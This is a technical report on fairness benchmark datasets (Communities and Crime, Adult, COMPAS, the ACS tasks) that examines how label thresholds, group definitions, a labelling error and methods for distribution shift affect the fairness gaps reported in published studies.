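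Cutoffs on the scaled columns are easy to misread. The 0.06 cutoff for Black population share is the median of the scaled column, and the median share in the unscaled version is 2.87%. Le Quy and colleagues describe the communities above 0.06 as dominated by Black people, but their "black" group contains every community where more than about 3% of residents are Black, and in many of these almost everyone is white. The label cutoff of 0.7 corresponds to about 1,700 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, while the median is 374 and the top 30% begins at about 680.

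Any cut also throws away information. With a cut at the median, communities with rates of 370 and 378 get different labels, while communities with rates of 378 and 4,877 get the same one.

The choice of cuts also changes the base rates. Le Quy and colleagues count 122 high-crime communities, 115 among the 1,038 in the "black" group and seven among the other 956, so the base rates are 11.1% and 0.7%. The base rates for other cuts can be estimated from the correlation of 0.63 by assuming that a community's ranks on Black share and crime are related as in a two-variable normal distribution. This method also gives 115 of the 122 for Le Quy and colleagues' own cuts, so it seems to work reasonably well here. The first three rows below are estimates made this way, and the last row uses the actual counts.

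| Label cut | Group cut | High-crime communities | Communities in the group | Base rate in the group | Base rate outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.06 | 997 | 1,038 | 71% | 27% |
| Top 30% | 0.06 | 598 | 1,038 | 47% | 11% |
| Top 30% | Top 30% | 598 | 598 | 59% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 122 | 1,038 | 11% | 0.7% |

A perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap equal to the difference in base rates. For the same data and groups, that gap is more than 40 points when the label is cut at the median and about 10 points when it is cut at 0.7. The disparity therefore looks smaller at the higher cut when measured as a difference, but larger when measured as a ratio. The base rate in the "black" group is 2.6 times that of the other group at the median and 15 times at 0.7. Accuracy is also hard to compare across cuts. A model that labels every community low-crime is right 50% of the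 time with the median cut, 70% when the top 30% are labeled high-crime, and 94% with a cut at 0.7.

The highest cut also leaves too few records to measure an equalized odds gap, as with the foreign workers in German credit. Only seven high-crime communities are outside the "black" group, so a 30% test set would contain about two of them.

Researchers must also decide which label is positive. Le Quy and colleagues chose high crime, so the equal opportunity gap compares how often the model correctly identifies high-crime communities in each group. If low crime were the positive label, the gap would compare how often the model correctly identifies low-crime communities, and the rate outside the "black" group would be calculated from 949 communities instead of seven. The better choice depends on what happens to a community that the model flags, but the dataset isn't tied to any particular decision.

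### Splits by state

Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019) held out whole states in *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML* to study whether a model could be fair in a new place when only a few local records were available. Their method, Fair-MAML, trains a model on many small tasks so that it adapts easily to a new one, and adds a penalty for unfairness.

They treated each state as a task and kept the 30 states with at least 20 communities. In each run they trained on 25 states and held out five chosen at random. For each held-out state, they adapted the model using ten communities and tested it on the rest. They labelled a community high-crime if it was in the top half of its own state. The protected group was communities where Black people were the largest or second-largest racial group. This definition is very broad, since a town that is 96% white and 2% Black would qualify if every other group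 were smaller.

Fair-MAML balanced accuracy and fairness better than an ordinary neural network with the same penalty and the same ten local communities, averaged over the held-out states and three runs. LAFTR, an older method for transferring fair models, produced nothing useful with ten communities, but with 50 it did about as well as Fair-MAML.

In a further experiment, Slack and colleagues held out one randomly chosen state and trained two models with different penalties:

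| Penalty | Accuracy | Fairness ratio in the held-out state |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 69% | 87% |
| Equal opportunity | 64% | 63% |

Each ratio is the protected group's rate divided by the other group's, so 100% means the rates are equal. The ratios cannot be converted into gaps without the rates. For example, a ratio of 87% could come from rates of 87% and 100%, a gap of 13 points, or from rates of 26% and 30%, a gap of about 4 points. The accuracy is modest, because a model that gave every community in the state the same label would be right about half the time.

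These results show that a model can adapt to a new state, but they provide little evidence of how much fairness it loses there, because Slack and colleagues report no comparable figures for the training states. The test sets can also be very small. A state with 20 communities has only ten for testing, so one community changes the accuracy by 10 percentage points, and each group-label cell has two or three communities on average.

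Slack and colleagues label a community high-crime if its crime rate is above its state's median, so about half of the communities in every state are high-crime. This removes almost all label shift between states, but it creates concept shift. Two communities with identical features and 400 violent crimes per 100,000 residents get different labels if one is in a state where the median is 300 and the other is in a state where it is 600.

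The missing police data may have affected this experiment too. Slack and colleagues shifted the averages of the features in the held-out state's data and looked for changes that made the model unfair. The number of police officers was one of the features that best predicted unfairness, and they give its original average as 77.4 per community. The average is 499 among the 343 communities with police data, but 77.3 across all 2,215 communities if missing values are counted as zero, so they appear to have replaced the missing values with zeros. If so, their warning that a couple of dozen extra officers could make the model unfair partly reflects which towns the survey covered.

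Two later papers on fair learning from small tasks use the same cut within each state. *A Primal-Dual Subgradient Approach for Fair Meta Learning* (2020) treats each state as a task and compares Black and non-Black communities. *Fairness-Aware Online Meta-learning* (2021) presents 43 states one at a time in random order and tests whether the model stays fair as they arrive. Both therefore share the advantages and problems of Slack and colleagues' design.

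Outside fairness research, *Multi-Source Transfer Learning of Sparse Single-Index Models* (2026) uses the state column to form two source domains and one target domain of about equal size. It predicts the crime rate from a single weighted combination of features. It avoids the problem with state medians because it does not threshold the rate, but the experiment tests only prediction and does not compare groups.

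A more direct test of fairness under shift would fix the cut on the source states, apply it to the target, and report the gaps on both. Whole regions would give larger test sets than single states. The unscaled version has 620 communities in the Northeast and 631 in the South, including those without a crime rate. If a model trained on the Northeast had a wider gap in the South, the cause could be a difference in racial make-up, in the overall crime rate, or in the relation between the features and crime. It could also be a difference in how police record crimes, since the dispute over counting rapes shows that states do not always record them the same way.

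## Adult, COMPAS and the other datasets in common use

Adult and COMPAS appear in far more fairness papers than German credit or Communities and Crime. Adult covers people who answered a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict who earned more than \$50,000 a year. COMPAS covers criminal defendants in one Florida county, and the task is to predict which of them the police arrested again within two years. The table below compares Adult and COMPAS with Law School, Heritage Health and a newer group of tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), which researchers download through the folktables software package.

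| Dataset | Each row | Period | Rows | Usual sensitive attributes | Label | Natural shift possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Survey respondent | 1994 | 48,842 | Sex, race, age | Income above \$50,000 | No: one survey, no state column |
| COMPAS | Defendant | 2013–2014 | 7,214 | Race, sex | New arrest within two years | By date, but only after correcting an error |
| Law School | Law student | 1991 | 20,798 | Race, sex | Passed the bar exam | Not by year; some school features |
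| Heritage Health | Patient | Three unnamed years | About 113,000 | Age | Charlson index above zero | Between years |
| ACS tasks | Survey respondent | 2014–2018 | 0.6 to 3.2 million per task in 2018 | Race, sex | Income, employment and three others | Between years and states |

Papers use the name "Law School" for different datasets. In the version that Le Quy and colleagues describe, about 89% of the students passed the bar exam, so a model that predicts a pass for everyone is about 89% accurate. *AIM* (2024) instead uses admissions data from 25 law schools, where the label is the admission decision. The exam data covers only people whom a law school had already admitted, so a fairness gap measured on it is not comparable with one measured on the admissions data.

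Heritage Health contains insurance claims that a Californian network of doctors released in 2011 for a public competition. Competitors had to predict how many days each patient would spend in hospital the following year. Fairness papers usually predict the Charlson index instead, a score summarizing a patient's serious illnesses. The claims are labeled Y1, Y2 and Y3 instead of dated, so researchers can train on one year and test on a later one, but they don't know which calendar years they are comparing.

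### Adult and the \$50,000 cut

Adult's documentation gives its source only as the 1994 census database, which could mean several products. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced it to the annual supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. They compared Adult's columns one at a time with more than 400 candidate variables, and accepted a match only if every row in Adult still had an identical counterpart in the survey.

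This worked for 13 of the 15 columns and almost worked for country of birth. Ding and colleagues left out the remaining column, "fnlwgt", because it is a weight that the Census Bureau calculates to make the sample represent the population, not a characteristic of the person. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows, 689 more than Adult, and it includes each person's actual income, which Adult reduces to above or below \$50,000.

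That threshold was high for 1994, when the median income was \$26,000. It was at the 76th percentile of individual incomes overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicts a low income for everyone would therefore be right about 76% of the time overall, 88% for Black people and 89% for women. Ding and colleagues report that logistic regression reaches 85%, 91.4% and 92.7%. Its accuracy is higher for Black people and women mainly because so few of them have incomes above the threshold. It improves on the constant prediction by about 9 percentage points overall, but by less than 4 for each of these groups.

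Ding and colleagues had the actual incomes, so they could vary the cut from \$6,000 to about \$70,000 and train a new model at each value. Accuracy, the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap all varied substantially. The researchers also tested three standard ways to reduce the gaps: changing the data before training, adding a constraint during training, and adjusting each group's decision threshold afterwards. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a cut near \$25,000 than with one near \$50,000. One likely reason is that when few people are above the cut, a method can equalize the groups' rates by changing few predictions. A researcher who tests a method only on Adult may therefore underestimate how much it reduces accuracy.

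The cut also affected the trade-off between fairness criteria. When training enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the cut rose. The highest cuts left so few positive labels that the confidence intervals were too wide to compare the methods on equal opportunity.

### The American Community Survey tasks

Ding and colleagues proposed five new tasks to replace Adult, using data from the American Community Survey. The Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and the law requires them to respond. The last two columns below compare the accuracy of always predicting the more common label with that of gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees.

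| Task | Positive label | People included | Rows in 2018 | Constant prediction | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above \$50,000 | Workers over 16 with an income of at least \$100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below \$30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
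| ACSEmployment | Employed | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | Employed people over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

On ACSMobility, gradient boosting is only two points more accurate than predicting that nobody moved. A rule that makes the same prediction for everyone has gaps of zero in demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, so small gaps on this task may only mean that the model has learned little.

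Researchers can build each task for a single year and state. Results differ between states even when each model is tested in the state where it was trained. On ACSIncome, adjusting the groups' thresholds to reach demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Someone who tested the method in only one state could easily have misjudged how much it reduces accuracy.

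Ding and colleagues kept the \$50,000 threshold in ACSIncome so that it could stand in for Adult. Because of inflation, \$50,000 in 1994 was worth about \$85,000 in 2018. About 37% of the people in ACSIncome are above the threshold, compared with about 24% in Adult. Training on Adult and testing on ACSIncome with this threshold therefore also changes what the label means, because the same dollar amount marks a lower position in the ACSIncome income distribution.

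The same problem affects one of Ding and colleagues' own comparisons. The equal opportunity gap between white and Black people was 11.5 points in their 1994 reconstruction and 14.8 points in the 2018 data, and they concluded that larger datasets and social progress don't automatically reduce disparities. This may be true, but their earlier experiment showed that the gap depends on the income threshold. Some or all of the increase could have come from the threshold moving from roughly the 76th percentile to the 63rd.

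### How ProPublica built the COMPAS data

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The dataset comes from journalists at ProPublica, who in 2016 investigated whether the score was biased against Black defendants. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists chose Broward County in Florida because it was a large jurisdiction that used the score in pretrial release decisions, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial.

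The journalists then searched court records up to 1 April 2016 for new offences, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The journalists counted a defendant as a recidivist if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years of the assessment, but ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. The label therefore records arrests, which are an imperfect measure of offending.

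The two-year recidivism label in the COMPAS data requires two years of records after each assessment, but for someone assessed in October 2014, the records ended after only about 18 months. ProPublica kept such people if the police had arrested them again and removed them otherwise. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, discovered the error by plotting the number of defendants against assessment date.

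| Date of assessment | No new arrest within two years | New arrest within two years | Share with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 April 2014 | 3,963 | 2,253 | 36.2% |
| After 1 April 2014 | 0 | 998 | 100% |
| Whole file | 3,963 | 3,251 | 45.1% |

Many papers use a smaller version with 6,172 defendants, which leaves out people whose assessment ProPublica couldn't match to a criminal charge. This does not fix the error, because the smaller version has 2,809 recidivists, or 45.5%, almost the same inflated rate as the full file.

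The error hardly affects ProPublica's best-known result. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions of a new arrest and found a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. All 998 extra people are recidivists, so removing them cannot change a false positive rate. Removing them also barely changes the overall true positive rate, because 62% of them had a medium or high score, compared with 63% of the other recidivists.

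The correction does change statistics that depend on the base rate. Among defendants with a medium or high score, the share with a new arrest falls from 61% to 52%. The base rate falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants.

Judging by the scores, the difference between the faulty and the corrected file is thus close to a label shift. A model trained on the faulty file will overestimate risk. If the extra recidivists resemble the others in every feature, the formula used above for German credit corrects a predicted risk of 50% to about 41%.

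The consequences are worse for anyone who studies natural shift by splitting the file by date. If a researcher trains on 2013 and tests on the second half of 2014, everyone in the test set is a recidivist. The base rate appears to jump to 100%, and the false positive rate is undefined because nobody has a negative label. Removing the 998 people solves this, but leaves only 15 months of assessments from one county. Barenstein also found an unexplained drop in assessments in June and July 2013, which anyone splitting by date would have to take into account.

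In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues argued that COMPAS is a poor general benchmark even apart from this error. One reason is selection, since defendants can only be rearrested while they are free. If judges detain one group more often, the released members of that group may differ from its other members in ways that the data do not show. Fabris and colleagues add that the dataset does not clearly indicate who was detained before trial, which makes the problem hard to correct.

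Researchers have been slow to heed these warnings. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) uses five benchmark datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and states that they need no further cleaning for fairness research.

### How often researchers use each dataset

The counts by Fabris and colleagues cover articles from 2014 to June 2021, so they are dated. Communities and Crime ranked next after Adult, COMPAS and German credit, with 26 articles, followed by Bank Marketing with 19, Law School with 17 and Credit Card Default with 11. Heritage Health had at most seven. More than 100 of the survey's 226 datasets appeared in only one article. Le Quy and colleagues, writing at about the same time, included only public tabular datasets that at least three fairness papers had used, which left 15.

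Newer counts cover narrower fields. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) examines methods that train one model across several institutions without pooling their data. It found Adult in 33 of 48 works and COMPAS in a quarter. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counts 48 uses of Adult, 37 of German credit, 30 of COMPAS and 17 of the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a US survey of health care use. Because the fields differ, these figures can't show whether any dataset is becoming more or less popular, but Adult still ranks first, and German credit was still common six years after its code list was corrected. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) also builds its six test tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset.

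MEPS would be useful for studying natural shifts because it comes in yearly editions. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* uses the 2015 and 2016 editions as two separate benchmarks. A researcher could instead train on 2015 and test on 2016.

### Which datasets researchers have used for which shifts

The 2024 survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists the datasets that earlier papers used for each kind of shift. Only four are tabular: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, and the New York police stop-and-frisk data. The entries below describe how the source and target data differ.

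| Dataset | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Demographic shift | Dependence shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Features | Unseen classes | Time | Sex and race | |
| COMPAS | Features | Recidivism rate; unseen classes | | Sex and race | |
| German credit | Features | | | Sex and age | |
| Stop-and-frisk | Features; places | | Years | | Link between group and label, together with places |

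Adult comes from a single survey and has no dates, so the shift over "time" listed for it can only mean the order in which the experimenter presents the records. The entries for unseen classes come from work on anomaly detection, where the target contains kinds of records that were absent from training, which is a different problem from a change in the share of each label. The German credit experiments use a sex column that does not reliably record sex. For stop-and-frisk, the survey describes the places as different cities, but the police made all the stops in New York City, so the places are presumably parts of that city.

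Stop-and-frisk is the only one of the four datasets with a clear natural shift, since its records span several years and places. The list omits Law School as well as Communities and Crime. It also omits the ACS tasks, although the survey cites Chen and colleagues, who used census data from different years and states.

The survey concludes that nobody had yet designed a dataset specifically for fairness under distribution shift, and that existing datasets lack a clear definition of the shifts they contain. It calls for real-world data that cover several kinds of shift. The first claim is debatable, because Ding and colleagues built the ACS tasks for fairness research and included multiple years and states so that others could study shifts. The second is stronger, since several factors change at once between any two states in the ACS data.

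TableShift (Gardner and colleagues) specifies a source and a target for each of its 15 tasks, but it is mainly meant to measure losses in performance, not gaps between groups. Papers from 2026 still take their shifts from these collections. *ShapShift* uses the census tasks, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* uses TableShift. This suggests that no dataset of the kind the survey called for has become standard yet.

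### Proposed replacements

The ACS tasks are the best-known replacement for Adult, but they cover only the United States. Fabris and colleagues recommend looking for a dataset that suits the problem, and they describe more than 200. They also report that Bao and colleagues favour well-designed simulations.

In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) searched a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets for a European alternative. They wanted an openly available table, no more than 25 years old, that described people in Europe and had an outcome that was clearly good or bad for the person. Only 22 of the datasets were tables with a suitable outcome, and of these, 14 came from the United States and three from Europe. One of the European datasets was too old, and another, the Dutch census of 2001, required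 permission to use. That left Student Performance, which covers pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools.

Legast and colleagues then applied the same method for reducing unfairness to Adult, COMPAS and Student Performance, gradually tightening its fairness constraint. On Adult, the group gaps generally shrank. On COMPAS, a moderate constraint widened the gaps, and only a strict one narrowed them again. On Student Performance, there was little to correct because the model was already close to demographic parity and equal opportunity between boys and girls without any constraint.

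The gap in positive predictions was larger between pupils under 18 and those aged 18 or over. But older pupils are often in the class because they failed an earlier year, and it is reasonable to use past failure when predicting grades. Legast and colleagues therefore question whether age should count as a sensitive attribute here.

The two schools provide a natural shift, but the dataset is very small. The Portuguese-language version has 649 pupils, only about 100 of whom have the less common label. Dividing those 100 by school and sex leaves an average of 25 in each cell, before the researcher sets any aside for testing.

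## Shifts in the features, made by biased sampling or added noise

Biased sampling makes a record's chance of entering the source or target data depend on its features. This can produce a true covariate shift, though often an extreme one. Adding noise to the feature values is closer to measurement error, and in at least one prominent test the noise was too small to change much.

### Sampling along a principal component

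Rezaei, Liu, Memarrast and Ziebart used biased sampling in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* on German credit, COMPAS, a dataset about drug use and another about heart rhythm. They first rescaled the non-categorical features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then computed the first principal component of the features and the sensitive attribute together. This is the weighted combination of columns that varies most across the records, and it gives each record a single score.

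Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of these scores. Rezaei and colleagues drew 40% of the records without replacement as the source, weighting each record by the density at its score of a Gaussian with mean $\mu+\alpha$ and standard deviation $\sigma/\beta$. They then drew another 40% of the full dataset as the target from the remaining records, using a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. On German credit, the source and target have 400 records each, and 200 are unused.

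They used three settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The last two columns below were calculated for this report, assuming that the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Setting | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Source records with below-average scores | Target records with below-average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to no shift | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Mild | 1 | 2 | 7% | 79% |
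| Strong | 1.5 | 3 | 0.2% | 80% |

Even the mild setting separates the two samples almost completely, because the source takes so many records from a narrow range of scores that few are left there for the target. The real separation is probably somewhat weaker, because $\alpha$ is a fixed distance and the first component varies at least as much as any one rescaled column. Even with a standard deviation of 1.5, though, only about 2% of the source records in the strong setting would have below-average scores.

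The first setting also contains some shift. Under the same assumption, a record with an average score has a 53% chance of entering the source and a 41% chance of entering the target. For a record two standard deviations from the average, the chances are 10% and 21%, so the target has more records far from the average. Rezaei and colleagues note that drawing such large samples without replacement can produce distributions far from the intended Gaussians.

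### Whether this is a pure covariate shift

A covariate shift requires $P(Y\mid X,A)$ to stay the same. Write $S=1$ if a record enters the source. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y\mid x,a,S=1)=P(y\mid x,a)\,\frac{P(S=1\mid x,a,y)}{P(S=1\mid x,a)}.$$

The fraction equals 1 if the label does not affect selection once the features and group are known. This condition holds here because the chance of selection depends only on the scores, which Rezaei and colleagues computed without the labels. It also holds for the target, because removing the source records first does not involve the labels either. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the same condition for biased sampling and adds that every kind of record must have some chance of entering both samples. A Gaussian is never zero, so this second requirement is met in theory, but in the strong setting some of the chances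 are negligible.

The sampling therefore produces a pure covariate shift only for a model that uses all the columns that determined the selection. Suppose that among applicants with the same features apart from group, 60% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 repay. If the source has equal numbers of both groups at those features, 70% repay. If the target has four members of group 0 for every member of group 1, 64% repay. The repayment rate within each group is unchanged, but for a model without the group column this is a concept shift.

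Even a pure covariate shift can change the base rates and group shares, as in the example of the lender whose younger applicants lost income. If a fairness gap widens after principal-component sampling, we know that the shift in the features caused it, but not whether it did so by changing the base rates or the mix of people within each group-label cell.

### Importance weighting

The standard correction for covariate shift is to give each source record a weight that reflects how much more common such records are in the target:

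$$w(x,a)=\frac{P_t(x,a)}{P_s(x,a)},\qquad \mathbb{E}_t[f(X,A,Y)]=\mathbb{E}_s[w(X,A)\,f(X,A,Y)].$$

The function $f$ can be a model's loss or any other quantity the researcher wants to average over the target. In the lender example, the share of younger applicants with low incomes rose from 50% to 70%. Each low-income record in that group gets a weight of $0.7/0.5=1.4$, and each high-income record gets $0.3/0.5=0.6$. Of the 600 younger applicants who would repay, the 200 with low incomes count as 280, and the 400 with high incomes count as 240. The rule approves only applicants with high incomes, so the weighted true positive rate is 240 out of 520, or 46%. This equals the true positive rate on the target, and the lender can calculate it without target labels.

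Importance weighting fails when the source has very few records of a kind that is common in the target. Suppose only four of 400 source borrowers lie in a region that contains half of the target. Each of the four gets a weight of 50, and the others get about 0.5 each. The precision of a weighted average depends roughly on the effective number of records, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is about 16 here. If one of the four borrowers had defaulted instead of repaying, the estimated repayment rate for that half of the target would fall by 25 percentage points.

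Rezaei and colleagues cite the condition that the average weight over the target must be finite, because otherwise the error of a finite sample has no guaranteed bound. They mistakenly say that two Gaussians with equal spread and slightly different means already violate it. If the means are $\delta$ standard deviations apart, the average weight is $e^{\delta^2}$, which is about 1.3 for half a standard deviation and 55 for two. The average is infinite only when the source's standard deviation is at most 0.71 of the target's. The Gaussians with $\beta=2$ and $\beta=3$ in their experiment are that narrow, so the concern does apply there.

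According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing theory assumes that the weights are bounded or known exactly. *Calibrated Counterfactual Conformal Fairness (C3F)* (2025) applies weighting to conformal prediction, where a model returns a set of labels meant to include the true one with a chosen probability. The error in that probability depends on the average squared weight within each group, so a small group with a few very large weights can have a poor guarantee even when the average across the whole dataset is low.

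Weighting is much easier when only the group shares change. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) trained models on samples of Adult in which as few as 10% of the people were women, and tested them on a target with equal numbers of women and men. The largest weight is therefore $0.5/0.1=5$. Weighting reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.098 to 0.079 and kept accuracy at about 83%. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* also changed group shares within each label for equalized odds, so its results on Adult and COMPAS do not test a shift in the features.

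### A predictor for the worst case

Rezaei and colleagues trained their predictor to minimize its loss on the least favourable labels that the target data could plausibly have, rather than weighting the source labels. A second model, the adversary, assigns label probabilities to each target record to maximize the predictor's loss. These probabilities must stay consistent with certain averages in the source data, such as the average loan amount among good credits.

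Without the fairness requirement, this problem has a simple solution. With one weight in the vector $\theta$ for each feature, the predicted chance of a positive label is

$$\mathbb{P}(Y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{P_s(x)}{P_t(x)}\,\theta^\top x\right)}.$$

This is logistic regression with an additional factor, the inverse of the importance weight. Where source and target records are equally common, the factor is 1 and the model is ordinary logistic regression. Where source records are ten times rarer than target records, a prediction of 88% becomes 55%. The model therefore gives predictions closer to 50% for people who are rare in the source data, while importance weighting relies heavily on the few source records that resemble them.

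For fairness, Rezaei and colleagues added a penalty on the equal opportunity gap. The target has no labels, so they calculated the penalty from the adversary's labels. They also used the version without the fairness penalty to estimate how many people in each group have a positive label, and required the adversary to match that estimate. Finally, they searched for the penalty weight that brought the expected gap to zero.

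The method still needs the ratio of the two densities. Rezaei and colleagues estimated it from the first two principal components and added a small constant to every density to avoid extreme values. On the drug data, their results were very sensitive to the quality of these estimates. But selection depended only on the first component, so the true ratio does too, and they could have approximated it from their sampling rule. Using that ratio to compare the methods would have shown how much of the error came from the methods and how much from estimating the densities.

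### Results on German credit and COMPAS

Rezaei and colleagues drew ten pairs of samples for each setting and compared their robust method with six others. These included ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with importance weights, two methods that enforce fairness without considering the shift, and a weighted version of one of those two. The robust method had the smallest average equal opportunity gap in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and setting. In four of those ten, it also matched or beat the best competitor's prediction error.

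On German credit, the robust method had the smallest gap in all three settings, and its error was similar to that of the other methods. As the shift grew, the gap widened for every other method except the robust predictor without the fairness penalty. The methods that enforced equal true positive rates on the source also became less fair on the target. The groups come from the miscoded sex column, so the gap is not between women and men. Its size is also quite uncertain because the target has 400 records.

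On COMPAS, with race as the attribute, the robust method again had the smallest gap, and the lowest error as the shift grew. But the sampling itself seemed to help fairness. In the stronger settings, the best penalty weight was close to zero, so the method had little unfairness to correct. The robust predictor without a fairness penalty performed almost as well, as did a method that enforced fairness on the source alone. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts a trained model's predictions by group, still got worse.

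The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since reversing every score gives an equally valid component. A positive $\alpha$ can therefore move the source towards either end of the data, depending on the software. If Rezaei and colleagues had also moved the source the other way, the effect on either dataset might have been the reverse, so their results don't show that covariate shift harms fairness on German credit and helps it on COMPAS.

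The robust predictor's cautious probabilities may also explain some of its success. Rezaei and colleagues define the equal opportunity gap for classifiers that output probabilities. Under that definition, a model that gives everyone a probability near 50% has almost no gap, however little it has learned. If they measured the gap this way in their experiments, that would explain why the robust predictor did well on German credit without a fairness penalty. A comparison based on yes-or-no decisions would show whether its advantage remains.

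### A sharper split and a different remedy

Havaldar and colleagues used a similar sampling method on Communities and Crime, Adult, and the drug use and heart rhythm datasets. They drew 40% of the records as the target, with probability proportional to $e^{\gamma C}$, where $C$ is a record's score on the first principal component, and used the remaining 60% as the source, for training and validation. Their main experiments set $\gamma=10$, which gives a record about 22,000 times the weight of one whose score is one unit lower. The target therefore consists roughly of the records with the top 40% of scores.

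Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier while a second network tries to recover each person's group from its output. On Adult, its error and equalized odds gap both increased as Havaldar and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 10 and then to 20. The method of Rezaei and colleagues did worse than the new method on all four datasets. Importance-weighting methods were very unstable, and on the drug data the variance of their error was up to 20 to 40 times that of the new method.

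These comparisons disadvantage any method that needs density ratios, because the source and target samples barely overlap and the main experiments provided only 50 unlabelled target records for estimating the target's distribution. Rezaei and colleagues had 400 even on German credit. The results show that weighting is unreliable when the target sample is small and mostly outside the range of the source, but they do not show how it performs under a milder shift.

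Havaldar and colleagues' method reduces the difference between the groups' internal representations on the target. It also pushes the model towards confident predictions on target records that are rare in the source, whereas the robust predictor moves towards 50% on those records. Their theoretical justification assumes that the model never gives a very low probability to a label that is actually likely. This may be reasonable if the relation between features and label continues smoothly beyond the source. Otherwise, the model will make confident but wrong predictions, and there is no way to detect them from the unlabelled records.

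Another experiment shifted only one group and split the other at random. Errors were lower than when both groups shifted, but the equalized odds gap worsened more. On Communities and Crime, with communities grouped by whether most of their residents were white, an ordinary neural network and adversarial debiasing did about as well as the new method. Because selection depended on the group and none of the models used the group as an input, they could face the kind of concept shift described above, even though $P(Y\mid X,A)$ stayed the same.

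### Noise in the Communities and Crime features

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Your Fairness?*, kept the same records but changed their feature values. They trained on 1,500 communities and tested on the other 494, splitting both the crime rate and the share of Black residents into the top 30% and the rest. They whitened the features, which puts them on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1, and then added either Gaussian or uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the test data.

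The proposed method, curvature matching, extends adversarial training and needs no target data. For each training record, it estimates how sharply the loss curves near the current model. A small change in the data is likely to raise the loss more where the loss curves sharply, so a group whose records mostly have high curvature may lose more accuracy under a shift. The method therefore adds a penalty when the two groups have different distributions of curvature.

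The table gives the equalized odds gap in percentage points. This gap is the sum of the differences in the two error rates, so its largest possible value is 200.

| Method | Accuracy without noise | Gap without noise | Gap with Gaussian noise | Gap with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.05% | 63.22 | 60.13 | 64.21 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 84.79% | 39.84 | 39.84 | 36.81 |
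| LAFTR | 85.80% | 28.83 | 29.04 | 32.20 |
| Curvature matching | 85.20% | 28.17 | 28.69 | 27.11 |

The noise narrowed some gaps and widened others, and Gaussian noise left adversarial debiasing's gap unchanged to two decimal places. The largest increase was LAFTR's, at 3.4 points under uniform noise, but it may involve very few communities. If the base rates in the test set resemble those estimated earlier for these cuts, the smallest group-label cells have about 60 communities each. One changed prediction in such a cell moves the gap by about 1.7 points, so two could account for the whole increase.

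The results were similar when Wang and colleagues grouped communities by the share of divorced women. LAFTR's gap rose from 27.83 to 29.30 with Gaussian noise and 30.11 with uniform noise, while curvature matching's gap rose from 27.57 to 27.70 and 28.35, respectively.

Curvature matching has small gaps under noise, but most of its advantage over adversarial debiasing was already there without noise, when its gap was 28 points and that of adversarial debiasing was 40. In the journal version, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2023) also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the curvature penalty, the gap under Gaussian noise was 39.84, the same as for adversarial debiasing. With the curvature penalty but no adversary, it was 64.27, slightly worse than ordinary training. So curvature matching helped only in combination with adversarial training, and on this dataset it mainly improved fairness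 on the original distribution.

### What the noise represents

The Communities and Crime experiment is not strictly a test of covariate shift, although Wang and colleagues describe it as one in the journal version. The noise changes a community's features but not its label, so communities with identical recorded features may have different true ones. This weakens the relation between features and label, as measurement error does. The effect is negligible with noise this small. For a single normally distributed feature, the slope of the best straight-line prediction is multiplied by $1/(1+0.03^2)$, a drop of less than 0.1%.

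The noise is smaller than the rounding in the table, where values are recorded in steps of 0.01, typically about 0.05 standard deviations. A model whose predictions changed much under this noise would also be sensitive to how Redmond rounded the data.

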